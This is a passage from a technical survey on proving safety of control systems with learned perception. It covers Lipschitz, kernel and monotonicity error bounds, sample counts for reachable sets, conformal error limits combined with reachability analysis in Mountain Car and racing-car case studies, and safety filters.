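Write the requirement as h(x, d) ≤ 0 for every state x. The engineers choose d to make the largest value of h over the samples as small as possible. Call this value μ*. If h has Lipschitz constant L in x and every state lies within a distance ϱ of a sample, then the requirement holds everywhere if

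μ* + Lϱ ≤ 0.

For the lane car, h = |v| − 0.9. The largest sampled value is 0.25 − 0.9 = −0.65, and Lϱ is 0.15. The sum is −0.50, so the error is below 0.9 m at every offset. The engineers can check this condition only after solving the sampled problem. If it fails, they need more samples or a design with a larger margin.

In other applications, d might contain the coefficients of a barrier certificate, a function with a level curve that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and that the system cannot cross. The requirement then involves the plant's next state, so L must also bound how sharply the plant responds, and knowing such a bound is a strong assumption when the plant is unknown.

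The conversion also works with random samples. Suppose the worst error over all states is more than Lr above the largest sampled error. Then the error at every state within r of the worst one also exceeds the largest sampled error. If this neighbourhood has a larger probability than the violation rate the scenario approach permits, this contradicts the approach's guarantee.

For the lane car, let the random offsets be uniform between −1 m and 1 m. The smallest neighbourhood of radius 1 cm lies at the edge of the range and has probability 0.5%. If the largest error in 598 random measurements is again 0.25 m, the scenario approach alone shows with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of offsets give an error above 0.25 m. With L = 15, it follows that no offset gives an error above 0.40 m. This bound also holds with 95% confidence, because the random measurements might be unrepresentative. A grid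 of 101 measurements gives the same bound without the confidence qualification.

In six dimensions, random sampling requires about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ samples, almost 200 times as many as the grid, because a neighbourhood of the same radius in a corner has probability 0.005⁶.

### Kernel norms

Kernel methods assume more than a Lipschitz constant and often get a tighter bound from the same measurements. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two states are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), is 1 for identical states and close to 0 for states much further apart than the length ℓ. The method assumes that the error is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred at various states,

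v(x) = Σ cⱼ k(x, zⱼ),

or a limit of such sums. The norm of v, defined by ‖v‖² = Σ cᵢcⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ), becomes large if v is large or varies quickly. The engineers assume that it is at most B.

Suppose that each measurement mᵢ differs from the true error at xᵢ by at most ν, for example because the reference sensor is imperfect. For any weights wᵢ,

|v(x) − Σ wᵢmᵢ| ≤ B·P(x) + ν·Σ|wᵢ|,

where P(x)² = k(x, x) − 2Σ wᵢk(x, xᵢ) + Σ wᵢwⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

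P depends on where the samples are, not on the measured values. With suitable weights, it is zero at a sampled state and grows with distance from the samples. The bound involves no probability because the norm and the noise have fixed limits.

In the lane example, let ℓ = 0.1 m and B = 1.5 m. These values imply a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ = 15, the same as before. Halfway between two measurements, with a weight of one half on each, P is about 0.0087 and B·P is 0.013 m. If the reference sensor is wrong by at most 0.02 m, the bound is

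|v| ≤ 0.25 + 0.013 + 0.02 ≈ 0.28 m.

The Lipschitz argument gives a bound of 0.42 m for the same sensor. The kernel bound is tighter because limiting the norm restricts the curvature of v as well as its slope, so the error cannot rise to a sharp peak between two measurements.

However, nobody knows B. Engineers can compute the smallest norm of any function that fits the data, but the true error function may have a larger norm, which is the same problem as with an estimated slope.

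For a network with ReLU neurons, there may be no correct value of B, because the network's output normally has kinks, while sums and limits of Gaussian kernels are infinitely smooth. A rougher kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), permits kinks but weakens the bound. With the same ℓ and a limit of 1.5 m on the corresponding norm, the term B·P rises from 0.013 m to 0.47 m.

Bounded noise is also an assumption. Zhang and Soudjani note that earlier methods based on Gaussian-process regression, which is related to these kernel methods, assume additive noise that is either bounded or has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their own method needs neither condition and would allow even Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, but its guarantees are weaker because they are probabilistic and asymptotic.

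*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) gives a simpler estimator for perception. It estimates the state behind a new image by averaging the recorded states of all training images within a chosen distance of the new one. A larger distance averages out more of the noise because it includes more images, but the states in those images may differ more. If the camera mapping is smooth and the noise has mean zero, the error bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any fixed image with at least one training image nearby. This is weaker than a bound that holds for all images at once, and it does not cover images unlike those in the training data.

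### Monotonicity

Engineers can avoid an unknown constant altogether if the network's position estimate y never decreases as the car moves to the right. Let x lie between neighbouring measured offsets a and b. Then y(x) lies between y(a) and y(b), and

v(x) = y(x) − x ≤ y(b) − a = v(b) + (b − a).

The same argument limits the error in the other direction. With measurements 2 cm apart, the error is at most 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27 m.

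Monotonicity saves more measurements in higher dimensions. If the estimate is also monotone in each of the other five conditions, such as speed or the height of the sun, then for a given offset the largest and smallest estimates occur where those conditions are at the ends of their ranges. The engineers then need only 101 × 2⁵ = 3,232 measurements, instead of 10¹², to prove the bound of 0.27 m. However, the assumption is implausible for many conditions. For example, the estimate may shift left, then right, then left again as the sun rises.

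A network is monotone by construction if it has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease, because each layer then preserves the order of its inputs. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that such networks can have limited expressive power. With ReLU neurons, for example, their slope can never fall as an input increases. The function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) from the earlier two-neuron example never decreases, but it levels off, so no ReLU network with only non-negative weights can represent it. The paper instead proposes Max-Monotone Networks, which can approximate any monotone function, and uses them as barrier certificates, not for perception.

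A project described by CPS-VO, an online hub for cyber-physical systems research, proposes monotone networks for cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The project aims for deterministic bounds on errors outside the training data, although these networks are harder to train, according to its description. But the lane argument holds only if the camera and the network together preserve order, and a network that is monotone in its pixels is not automatically monotone in the car's position. As the car moves, a lane marking darkens the pixels it leaves and brightens the ones it enters, so neither the earlier image nor the later one is brighter everywhere.

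Monotonicity also helps show what networks can approximate. *Universal Approximation Power of Deep Residual Neural Networks via Nonlinear Control Theory* (Tabuada and Gharesifard, 2020) treats a deep network as a control system that moves points through space. Control theory shows when such a system can steer finitely many points to chosen targets, and monotonicity extends the match from those points to a whole bounded region, with an error as small as desired. This proves that a suitable network exists but gives no error bound for a particular trained network. The journal version has a corrigendum, listed in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), so the exact conditions are best taken from the corrected text.

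For a model of the plant, knowing the form of the equations can help even more. Suppose engineers know that the lane car obeys x′ = ax + bu but don't know a and b. An offset of 0.2 m with a command of −0.1 m leads to an offset of 0.1 m, and an offset of 0.1 m with a command of 0.1 m leads to an offset of 0.2 m. These two noise-free measurements give a = b = 1, which determines the next offset for every state and command. Samari and colleagues describe the general result that one sufficiently varied run is enough to determine a linear system. If the plant isn't linear, two measurements don't determine the next offset for other states and commands.

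### How high coverage can miss a distant state

Engineers can also sample a system's final states and infer the reachable set directly. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 drives end within 0.3 m of the lane centre and the other ends 0.8 m away. A set that extends 0.3 m to either side of the centre covers 99.9% of drives, but it misses a reachable state by half a metre.

To exclude such misses, Liu and colleagues require the estimated set to be within a distance r of the true one. Precisely, no point of either set may be further than r from the other set. Mathematicians call the smallest such r the Hausdorff distance. They prove that samples can achieve this under three conditions:

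- The set of starting states has no thin spikes. In effect, every starting state lies in a ball of radius r₀ that is entirely inside the set.
- The equations of motion have a Lipschitz constant L, so the distance between two runs grows by at most a factor of e^(LT) over time T.
- The sampling density is at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density everywhere in the starting set.

Together, these conditions give every part of the reachable set a minimum probability. Consider the final states within r of some reachable state. All runs that start within e^(−LT)r of the corresponding starting state end up among them. Because the starting set has no spikes, this starting neighbourhood contains a full ball of half that radius. In n dimensions its probability is therefore at least

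ρ(e^(−LT) r/(2R))ⁿ,

where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. With enough samples, every such neighbourhood is likely to contain at least one.

#### How many samples are enough

Covering the reachable set with small balls and applying a union bound gives a sufficient number of samples:

N ≥ (4ⁿ e^(nLT) Rⁿ/(ρrⁿ)) · [ln(8ⁿ e^(nLT) Rⁿ/rⁿ) + ln(1/δ)].

With probability at least 1 − δ, every reachable state is then within r of a sampled final state. For a safety proof, engineers can enlarge the sampled set by r in every direction, so that it contains the reachable set with the same probability. To meet the full Hausdorff condition, they also have to limit how far their estimate extends beyond the true set.

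The lower bound applies to every method that uses independent samples. If

N < (e^(nLT) Rⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ rⁿ)) · ln(1/(2δ)),

then for some system that meets the conditions, the estimate is off by more than r with probability above δ.

The proof resembles the argument with the spike. It compares two starting sets that are identical except that each has a small hole in a different place. Over time the system expands each hole to a radius of slightly more than 2r, so no estimate can be within r of both reachable sets. The samples show which set is the true one only if at least one sample starts in the other set's hole, which is unlikely with too few samples.

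For R/r = 10, LT = 1, δ = 0.05 and uniform sampling (ρ = 1), the formulas give:

| State dimensions | Fewer samples can fail | This many always suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 163,000 |
| 4 | 39,000 | 3.4 billion |
| 6 | 7.3 million | 58 trillion |

Liu and colleagues describe the bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is true of their dependence on r in a fixed dimension, but the constants differ by a factor that grows as 8ⁿ. In six dimensions, the upper bound in the table is about eight million times the lower bound. The lower bound is also for the worst case, so a system whose runs spread apart less than L permits may need far fewer samples.

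#### Choosing the samples deliberately

The lower bound doesn't cover methods that choose each new sample in light of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues tested such a method on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, which have four, six and eight state variables. It moves the starting states in the direction that sends the final states furthest from those already found. From the rates at which the error fell, halving it would take roughly this many times as many samples:

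| State variables | Uniform sampling | Deliberate sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 |

Deliberate sampling helped in every case, but the number of samples it needed also rose with dimension. Liu and colleagues say it improves the constants but not the scaling. Their measurements look somewhat better than that, because the error also fell at a faster rate over the tested range.

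The condition on sampling density matters in practice too. In another experiment, the starting states filled the same disc but became rarer towards its edge. After a million runs, one estimator's average error was 0.0068 with uniform sampling and 0.18, about 26 times as large, with the density that fell off most steeply. Test drives have the same weakness if they mostly start near the lane centre and rarely near the edge of the permitted range.

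All of these results assume that L is known. They also apply only to systems without external inputs, such as a car under a fixed controller, and not to systems with a set of possible commands or disturbances.

### Sampled abstractions and missing mass

A finite abstraction divides the state space into cells and records which cells the system can reach from each cell in one step. A program called a model checker then searches all possible sequences of cells for a violation. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such an abstraction from samples by drawing random states, simulating one step from each, and adding the observed transition from the old cell to the new one.

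Sampling can miss a transition that the system can make. The missing mass is the total probability, under the sampling distribution, of all transitions not yet observed. It is also the probability that the next sample reveals a new transition. The Good–Turing method estimates it as c₁/N, where c₁ is the number of transitions seen exactly once in N samples. If many transitions have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. Because this estimate can be too low, Peper and colleagues use an upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ:

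missing mass ≤ c₁/N + (2√2 + √3)·√(ln(3/δ)/N).

The paper's example is a vehicle moving on a plane. With 10,000 samples, 12 transitions seen once and δ = 0.05, the bound on the missing mass is 0.0935. So with 95% confidence, the missing mass is below 0.1 and the abstraction contains every transition whose probability is at least 10%.

This conclusion is correct but guarantees very little. The example divides position and heading into 1,000 equal cells, so a uniformly random state falls in any given cell with probability 0.1%. No single transition can be more likely than that, so the guarantee covers no individual transition. Even covering a transition that every state in a cell makes would require lowering the bound to 0.001, which takes at least 85 million samples. If the states in a cell spread equally over ten successors, covering each transition takes 8.5 billion samples.

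Rare transitions may be the dangerous ones. A car might leave its lane only from a narrow strip at the edge of one cell. If no sample lands in that strip, the model checker treats the departure as impossible and may report a proof of safety that does not hold for the car. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that samples cannot distinguish an impossible transition from a rare one.

The missing mass also applies only to a single step from a uniformly random state. A controller takes the car through some cells far more often than others, so the probability of an unrecorded transition during a drive can be much higher. Even if the missing mass were 0.1 at every step, adding the probabilities over ten steps would give an upper bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing about the drive.

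The same limitation applies when engineers use samples to delete a transition from an abstraction. An abstraction may allow the vehicle to stay in one cell forever, even though the real vehicle always leaves. Peper and colleagues suggest removing this self-loop if every sampled run leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps. If all of 100 sampled runs do so, their formula gives 90% confidence that at least 97.7% of runs from that cell leave in time. (Their worked example gives 79%, apparently because it uses 10 runs in the formula instead of 100.) Under either figure, the cell could still contain a small group of states from which the vehicle never leaves.

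A Lipschitz constant can also extend a guarantee from sampled states to every state. According to Peper and colleagues, the abstraction tool SCOTS simulates one step from the centre of each cell and enlarges the result into a box, using a bound on how far nearby states can move apart. It then records a transition to every cell that the box touches. For the vehicle, this takes 1,000 simulated steps, and it misses no transition as long as the bound is valid.

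## Statistical error bounds inside sound reachability analysis

Engineers rarely know a Lipschitz constant for a camera network, but they often have good equations for the car and its controller. They can therefore bound the perception error statistically, from recorded drives, and then use that bound in a reachability analysis of the equations as if it were a worst-case bound. The first section did this by hand for the lane-keeping car. Geng and colleagues prove a general version of this argument and apply it to models of two vehicles.

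### How the probability carries over

Let H(x) be the limit on the error at state x. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, a new drive satisfies

|vₖ| ≤ H(xₖ)  at every step k from 0 to T.

Let X₁, X₂ and so on up to X_T be sound reachable sets for every permitted start and every sequence of errors within H. The proof is short:

1. If all errors on a drive stay within H, the drive is one of the cases that the reachability analysis covers, so its state lies in Xₖ at every step k.
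2. Such drives have probability at least 1 − α.
3. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, the state lies in Xₖ at every step k.

With the conformal limit of 0.4 m from 999 drives, the lane car stays within all of its reachable sets on a new drive with probability at least 95%. The 95% applies to the whole drive, so it doesn't fall with each step.

The true probability may be higher, because a drive can exceed the error limit and still stay inside the sets. For example, if the car is at the lane centre and the error is 0.6 m, the car moves only 0.3 m.

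The result depends on the assumptions of both methods. The reachability analysis needs correct equations and a correct set of starting states. Looseness in the analysis enlarges the sets but doesn't lower the probability. Conformal prediction requires the new drive to be exchangeable with the calibration drives and to last no more than T steps. The 95% is an average over calibration sets unless the engineers use the stricter rank.

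As with any conformal bound, the guarantee doesn't hold separately for each starting state. This is easy to overlook here because the reachable sets cover every permitted starting state.

### A separate limit for each region

A single limit has to be large enough for the states where the network performs worst. Suppose the lane car may start up to 0.8 m from the centre, and the network is less accurate near the edge of the lane. The error limit is 0.4 m at offsets above 0.5 m and 0.1 m at smaller ones. A single limit for the whole lane would have to be about 0.4 m. The two analyses give these bounds on the offset:

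| Step | Single limit | Limit for each region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| 1 | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.3 m |
| 4 | 0.425 m | 0.2 m |

The bound approaches 0.4 m with the single limit but 0.1 m with regional limits, because after two steps the car can no longer be in the region with large errors.

Geng and colleagues compute the regional limits with one conformal calculation per region. The score of a run in region i is the largest error while the state is in that region. The calculation sets the limit ηᵢ from these scores at miscoverage level αᵢ, and the levels must add up to α. By the union bound, the probability that the error exceeds the limit in at least one region is then at most α.

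A union bound over a few regions needs far fewer calibration runs than one over all time steps. With α = 0.05 split equally, finite limits require at least 139 calibration runs for seven regions and 1,799 for 90 separate time steps.

The split can be unequal. In a region where all runs have similar errors, the second-largest score is hardly larger than the twentieth-largest, so a very small αᵢ barely raises the limit. This leaves more of α for regions where a few runs have extreme errors.

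A genetic algorithm chooses the region boundaries and the levels together. It starts with 1,000 random candidates. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest by recombining and randomly altering the ones it kept. A candidate's rating is the sum of the limits at all recorded states, with more weight on frequently visited regions and on early time steps. Early errors matter more because the loop has more time to enlarge their effect. The algorithm uses this rating as a proxy for the size of the reachable sets, which would take far too long to compute for every candidate.

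Like the training of a network, this search must use different runs from those that set the final limits.

The main alternative is a 2024 method by Cleaveland, Lee, Pappas and Lindemann that gives each time step its own limit. A run's score is the largest value of wₜ|vₜ| over the run, where wₜ is a weight for step t. Dividing the conformal limit on the score by wₜ gives the limit at step t. This avoids the union bound. But if different cars reach a difficult corner at different times, the method has to allow large errors at every step when some car might be there.

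### Splitting and merging branches

State-dependent limits make the reachability analysis harder. After the first step in the lane example, the computed set extends 0.6 m either side of the centre, so one error limit applies to some of its states and the other limit to the rest. The verifier has to divide the set, apply the right limit to each part, and follow the resulting branches separately. Each branch may cross a boundary again, so the number of branches can grow exponentially.

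Geng and colleagues therefore cap the number of branches at B. If there are more, their algorithm draws a box around each branch and groups the branches into B clusters by the distance between the boxes' midpoints. It then replaces each cluster with one Taylor model whose polynomial is the average of the cluster's polynomials and whose error interval is wide enough to cover every branch in the cluster.

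The merged set contains all the original sets, so the analysis stays sound, but it may also contain states that were in none of them. For example, merging a branch that covers 0.1 m to 0.2 m with one that covers 0.3 m to 0.4 m adds the states between 0.2 m and 0.3 m.

### Mountain Car

In this standard control problem, a car with a weak engine has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Geng and colleagues use one network to estimate the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel greyscale image and a much smaller one to choose the thrust. The controller receives the true velocity because a single image doesn't reveal it, as Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the work, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*.

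The perception network was trained on images with varying contrast, but the experiment used blurred images, on which its errors depend strongly on the car's position. The researchers describe this as a distribution shift. Conformal prediction remains valid under this shift because it occurred between training and calibration, and the calibration and test runs had the same blur.

They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps. In the region-based versions, 500 runs served to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 to test them. The target was 95%. The table gives the results for an equal split of α, together with the time-based version that had the smallest total width:

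| Error limits | Total width over all steps | Largest width at one step | Hours | Test runs within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116.4 | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.072 | 0.203 | 100.1 | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107.3 | 95.4% |
| 5 regions | 5.141 | 0.163 | 131.0 | 94.7% |
| 6 regions | 4.933 | 0.154 | 159.3 | 94.7% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
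| Time-based | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

Using seven regions reduced the total width by 21% but took more than five times as long. With two or three regions, the sets were larger than the time-based ones. Letting the algorithm choose the split of α changed the total width by less than 4% and made it very slightly larger with seven regions.

The choice of region boundaries mattered more. With a single limit for all states, Waite and colleagues found a largest width of 0.939, more than half the length of the track. Seven regions of equal size reduced it to 0.203, and seven optimised regions reduced it to 0.115. Adding regions of equal size sometimes increased the width, which rose from 0.230 with four regions to 0.520 with five.

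The theorem requires reachable sets for all the starting positions, but these sets probably don't cover the full range. The runs start between −0.55 and −0.45, but Geng and colleagues report dividing the starting set into 200 intervals of width 0.0001, which add up to only a fifth of that range. The sets' largest widths also match figures that Waite and colleagues reported for starts between −0.51 and −0.49. Waite and colleagues did compute full-range sets for seven regions and for a time-based version, and the region-based sets were smaller at every step.

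#### Coverage slightly below the target

Five of the twelve region-based versions and two of the four time-based ones covered slightly less than 95% of the test runs. This is normal for a valid conformal limit, because 95% is an average over calibration sets (see the section on statistical guarantees). For a single limit from 1,500 runs, the true coverage varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, and measuring it on only 2,000 test runs adds a random error of about 0.5 points. The combined standard deviation is roughly 0.7 points, so results between 93.5% and 96.5% are unremarkable. The lowest observed coverage was 94.2%.

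The shortfalls are also not independent, because all versions were tested on the same runs. A test set that contains a few more of the difficult runs than usual lowers the coverage of every version.

These are the percentages of runs in which perception errors stayed within the limits. They don't measure how often the car left its reachable sets, which may have happened less often than the errors exceeded the limits.

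### The racing car

The second case study models a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner between two walls. A network receives 21 LiDAR distances and estimates how far the car's heading and position deviate from a reference line. A particle filter, which tracks 2,000 guesses about the car's state, smooths these estimates. The controller steers 15 degrees left or right, depending on the sign of the combined estimate.

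This controller causes most of the branching. Whenever the range of possible estimates includes zero, the verifier has to follow both a full left turn and a full right turn.

Geng and colleagues again used 4,000 runs, this time of 50 steps, or five seconds. The largest errors occurred near the corner, so they divided the floor area into regions. The table compares three region-based versions with an optimised split of α and two time-based versions:

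| Error limits | Total area of the sets | Verified distance to the wall | Hours | Test runs within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regions | 2.596 m² | 16.55 cm | 225.7 | 97.1% |
| 8 regions | 2.469 m² | 21.12 cm | 211.0 | 97.4% |
| 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 212.5 | 97.5% |
| Time-based, weights from 200 runs | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 195.5 | 94.6% |
| Time-based, weights from 300 runs | 2.479 m² | 19.99 cm | 198.0 | 94.7% |

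The advantage is much smaller than in Mountain Car. Nine regions reduced the total area by 0.5% compared with the best time-based version and increased the verified distance to the wall by about 1 cm. With four regions, both measures were worse than for the time-based versions in the table. However, the time-based method's solver ran out of memory when computing weights from 500 runs.

Coverage of 97.5% is too far above the target to be a sampling effect. The researchers attribute it to the union bound, which counts a run twice if its errors break the limits in two regions. If every bad run broke them in two regions, a total α of 5% would correspond to only 2.5% of runs.

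Merging branches had a large effect on the computing time:

| Most branches allowed | Total area | Verified distance to the wall | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49.3 |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 73.7 |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109.4 |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 212.5 |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 335.8 |

Using more than 100 branches did not increase the verified distance from the wall. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, a little more than halfway through the run, and most of the branching happens later. If engineers only need to know that the car misses the wall, they can use 100 branches instead of 500 and get the same result in a third of the time.

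### Stand-ins for image controllers

The method so far checks the position estimate from a perception network, so it needs a network that produces one. An end-to-end network turns an image directly into a command without estimating position, and there is often no correct command to compare its output with, as discussed in the first section.

Engineers can create a reference by training a small network h to imitate the image controller from the state alone. If c(z) is the image controller's command for image z, then

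c(z) = h(x) + e,

where e is the imitation error. They bound e by conformal prediction and analyse the loop with h and any error within the limit. *Bridging Dimensions* (2024), which Geng and colleagues list among the earlier combined methods, uses low-dimensional stand-ins of this kind.

A small e means that h closely imitates the image controller, not that the controller drives well. If the controller steers into a wall and h imitates it perfectly, e is zero and the reachability analysis shows the crash. The stand-in h only has to be accurate enough to give useful reachable sets and small enough for a verifier to handle.

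### Detectors that miss obstacles

An obstacle detector often outputs only yes or no, so a limit on the size of its error is useless. If a worst-case analysis allows the detector to miss the obstacle at one step, it has to allow a miss at every step, so its worst case is always a crash.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, bound the probability of detection instead. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count how often the detector succeeds in each. If it succeeds on 80 of 100 images in one bin, a standard 95% confidence interval for the detection probability in that bin is about 0.71 to 0.87.

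This interval is for the average over the bin, but the detector may work better at the near end than at the far end. The method therefore fits a smooth curve to all the data and widens the interval by how much the curve changes within the bin. If the curve changes by 0.1, the interval becomes 0.61 to 0.97. Narrow bins need less widening but contain fewer images, so their original intervals are wider.

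The result is an interval Markov model, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. A model checker finds the probabilities within these ranges, and the possible vehicle movements, that together make safety least likely. The engineers can then claim, with a chosen confidence, that the probability of safety is at least the computed value. With reachable sets, by contrast, the engineers choose the probability first and the analysis then finds the sets.

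Cleaveland and colleagues tested an emergency-braking system with the YOLO11 detector in the CARLA driving simulator. The car started 50 m from a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. For every bin width, the computed range for the probability of safety was consistent with this result. An earlier method that used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals never produced a range containing the true value.

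However, the guarantee depends on two assumptions that may fail on the road. The first is that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their tests.

The second assumption is that detections at different moments are independent once the car's state is known. If the detector misses 10% of images independently, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.1%, but it rises to 10% if the misses all come from low sun that lasts the whole approach. The confidence intervals have a similar weakness, because the 181,000 images came from only 500 runs.

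### Very large networks

Conformal prediction can also replace part of the analysis of the network itself. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki et al., 2025) studies segmentation networks, which assign a label such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. The goal is to find a set that contains the network's output for most of the permitted changes to one image.

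An earlier version trained a small network to imitate the large one, computed a sound reachable set for it, and enlarged the set by a conformal bound on the imitation error. The verifier ran out of memory on larger inputs. The new version instead records the large network's outputs for several thousand randomly changed images and forms their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. It replaces any other output with the nearest point in this hull and uses conformal prediction to bound the distance between the two. To save computation, it first compresses the outputs to fewer dimensions.

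One of the networks tested, BiSeNet, has 12.5 million parameters and produces 8.3 million output values for a street scene. The analysis took 18.3 minutes on average and used 8,000 calibration samples. With 99.7% confidence, the computed set contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of random changes.

The symbolic part contributes very little here because the hull contains every replaced output by construction, whatever the network computes. All the information about the network therefore comes from the samples. Hashemi and colleagues describe the changes as adversarial, but the guarantee applies to changes drawn at random from a chosen distribution. An attacker could look for changes in the 0.1% that the guarantee does not cover. The analysis also covers one image at a time, not a vehicle in motion.

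### Fitting the uncertainty of the whole model

All of the closed-loop methods above assume correct plant equations. Another approach uses data to determine how wrong the equations can be. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every time step, its reachable set contains every output that the real system can produce. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) adds unknown disturbances to ordinary equations. A linear program finds the disturbance limits that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement.

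If the program fits d parameters to n test runs, the expected coverage of a new, exchangeable run is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

With one parameter, this is the conformal guarantee for a limit equal to the largest score. Each further parameter weakens the guarantee as much as permitting one more violation would, as in the scenario approach.

Lützow and colleagues applied the method to a car brake on a test bench, at different temperatures and with dry, wet and corroded discs. They fitted a model to six tests, and its reachable sets also contained the measurements from two held-back tests. This is encouraging but proves very little about future braking. The model has disturbances in six places. Even if each needed only one parameter, six tests would guarantee an expected coverage of only 14%, and 95% would take 119 tests. The researchers acknowledge that useful guarantees would require considerably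 more tests.

Their main theoretical result is that if each part's model is reachset-conformant, so is the model of the whole system, whether the parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. The coverage formula also applies to the whole system, with d equal to the total number of parameters in all parts. For five parts with three variants each, engineers would need to analyse 15 variants instead of 243 complete systems.

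Each part must be tested under conditions similar to those it meets in the complete system. For example, a hydraulic unit tested only at one constant pressure may behave differently when a controller keeps changing the pressure.

Reachset conformance is also too weak for some specifications. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), gives the example of a resting pendulum that a single disturbance moves by either a or −a. The next two measurements are always equal. But the reachable set at each step contains both values, so the sets also allow a followed by −a. These sets are enough to prove that the pendulum never moves further than a, but not that it stays on one side. For properties of whole sequences, the model must be able to reproduce each measured sequence, a stricter condition called trace conformance.

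### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each command while the vehicle is operating and changes it if it could lead to an unsafe state. Suppose the lane camera's estimate is y and its error is at most 0.4 m. The true offset then lies within 0.4 m of y, and a steering command u keeps the car inside its 0.9 m margin if

|y + u| ≤ 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 m.

If the estimate is 0.3 m to the right and the controller commands a move of another 0.3 m to the right, the filter reduces the move to 0.2 m. If the error stays within its limit for a whole drive with probability at least 95%, the car with the filter stays in its lane for that drive with at least that probability.

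The filter looks only one step ahead and starts again from each new estimate, so looseness doesn't build up as it does in a long reachability analysis. However, a real car can move sideways only by a limited amount, so the filter must also ensure that a safe command will still exist at the next step.

A filter changes where the car goes, so engineers have to record the calibration runs with the filter switched on, as Jahanshahi and Chen did.

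### A chain with a statistical link

With all of these methods, the combined guarantee is only as good as its statistical part. If a change of season lowers the coverage of the error limit from 95% to 67%, as in the earlier example with more driving at dusk, the guarantee for the reachable sets also falls to 67%. Another 200 hours of verification would not restore the lost coverage, and verification can't reduce α either. Engineers would need 999,999 calibration runs to guarantee by conformal prediction that at most one run in a million breaks a single error limit.

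Given this objection, it is unclear why engineers should use reachability analysis at all. Without plant equations, they could use the same recorded runs to count how often the car left its lane, or apply conformal prediction directly to its position. Either method gives a probability for future runs under the same conditions. Waite and colleagues expect purely statistical sets to be too conservative because they ignore the dynamics, but both case studies compare only different limits on the perception error. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues described earlier, boxes fitted directly to the recorded states were smaller than the sets based on a model and its prediction error.

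The reachability analysis adds a guarantee, involving no probability, that if the errors stay within their limits, the car stays within the computed sets from every permitted start. This remains true when the starting positions change within the permitted set. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, moving the starts to the corners of that set sharply reduced the coverage of the fitted boxes but hardly affected the sets based on prediction error.

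With the conditional statement, engineers also know what to check after such a change, namely whether the perception errors are still within their limits. A test vehicle with an accurate position reference can measure these errors at every step, so it can detect a broken limit before the car leaves its lane. Counting lane departures reveals a problem only after a departure has happened.

The vehicle model may also be less reliable than the statistical part. The racing-car model assumes that the tyres never slip. If they do, the car can leave its reachable sets even though every perception error is within its limit, and the 5% doesn't account for this. Calibration runs generated with the same equations can't reveal the problem, because the simulated tyres don't slip. Waite and colleagues leave the transfer from simulation to a real vehicle for future work. Fitting the uncertainty of the whole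 model to measurements, as in the brake study, would account for slipping if it occurred in the tests.

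## What each guarantee can support in a safety argument

Before a vehicle with a learned component goes into service, its makers have to argue that it is safe enough. The argument starts from evidence, such as a proof or a set of test drives, and uses premises to reach a claim about the vehicle on the road. Worst-case bounds and statistical guarantees rely on different premises, and people disagree about which are easier to believe.

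### The argument for worst-case bounds

The argument for preferring a sound bound has three premises:

1. A sound bound holds for every case in the model.
2. The model contains every case that the vehicle will meet.
3. A guarantee for every case is stronger than a guarantee for most cases.

Premise 1 is true by definition, but a claimed proof can be wrong. Verifiers have bugs, and rounding can invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Independent proof checkers and explicit rounding bounds answer most of this objection. However, there is little evidence of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false in practice, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that nobody collects these figures.

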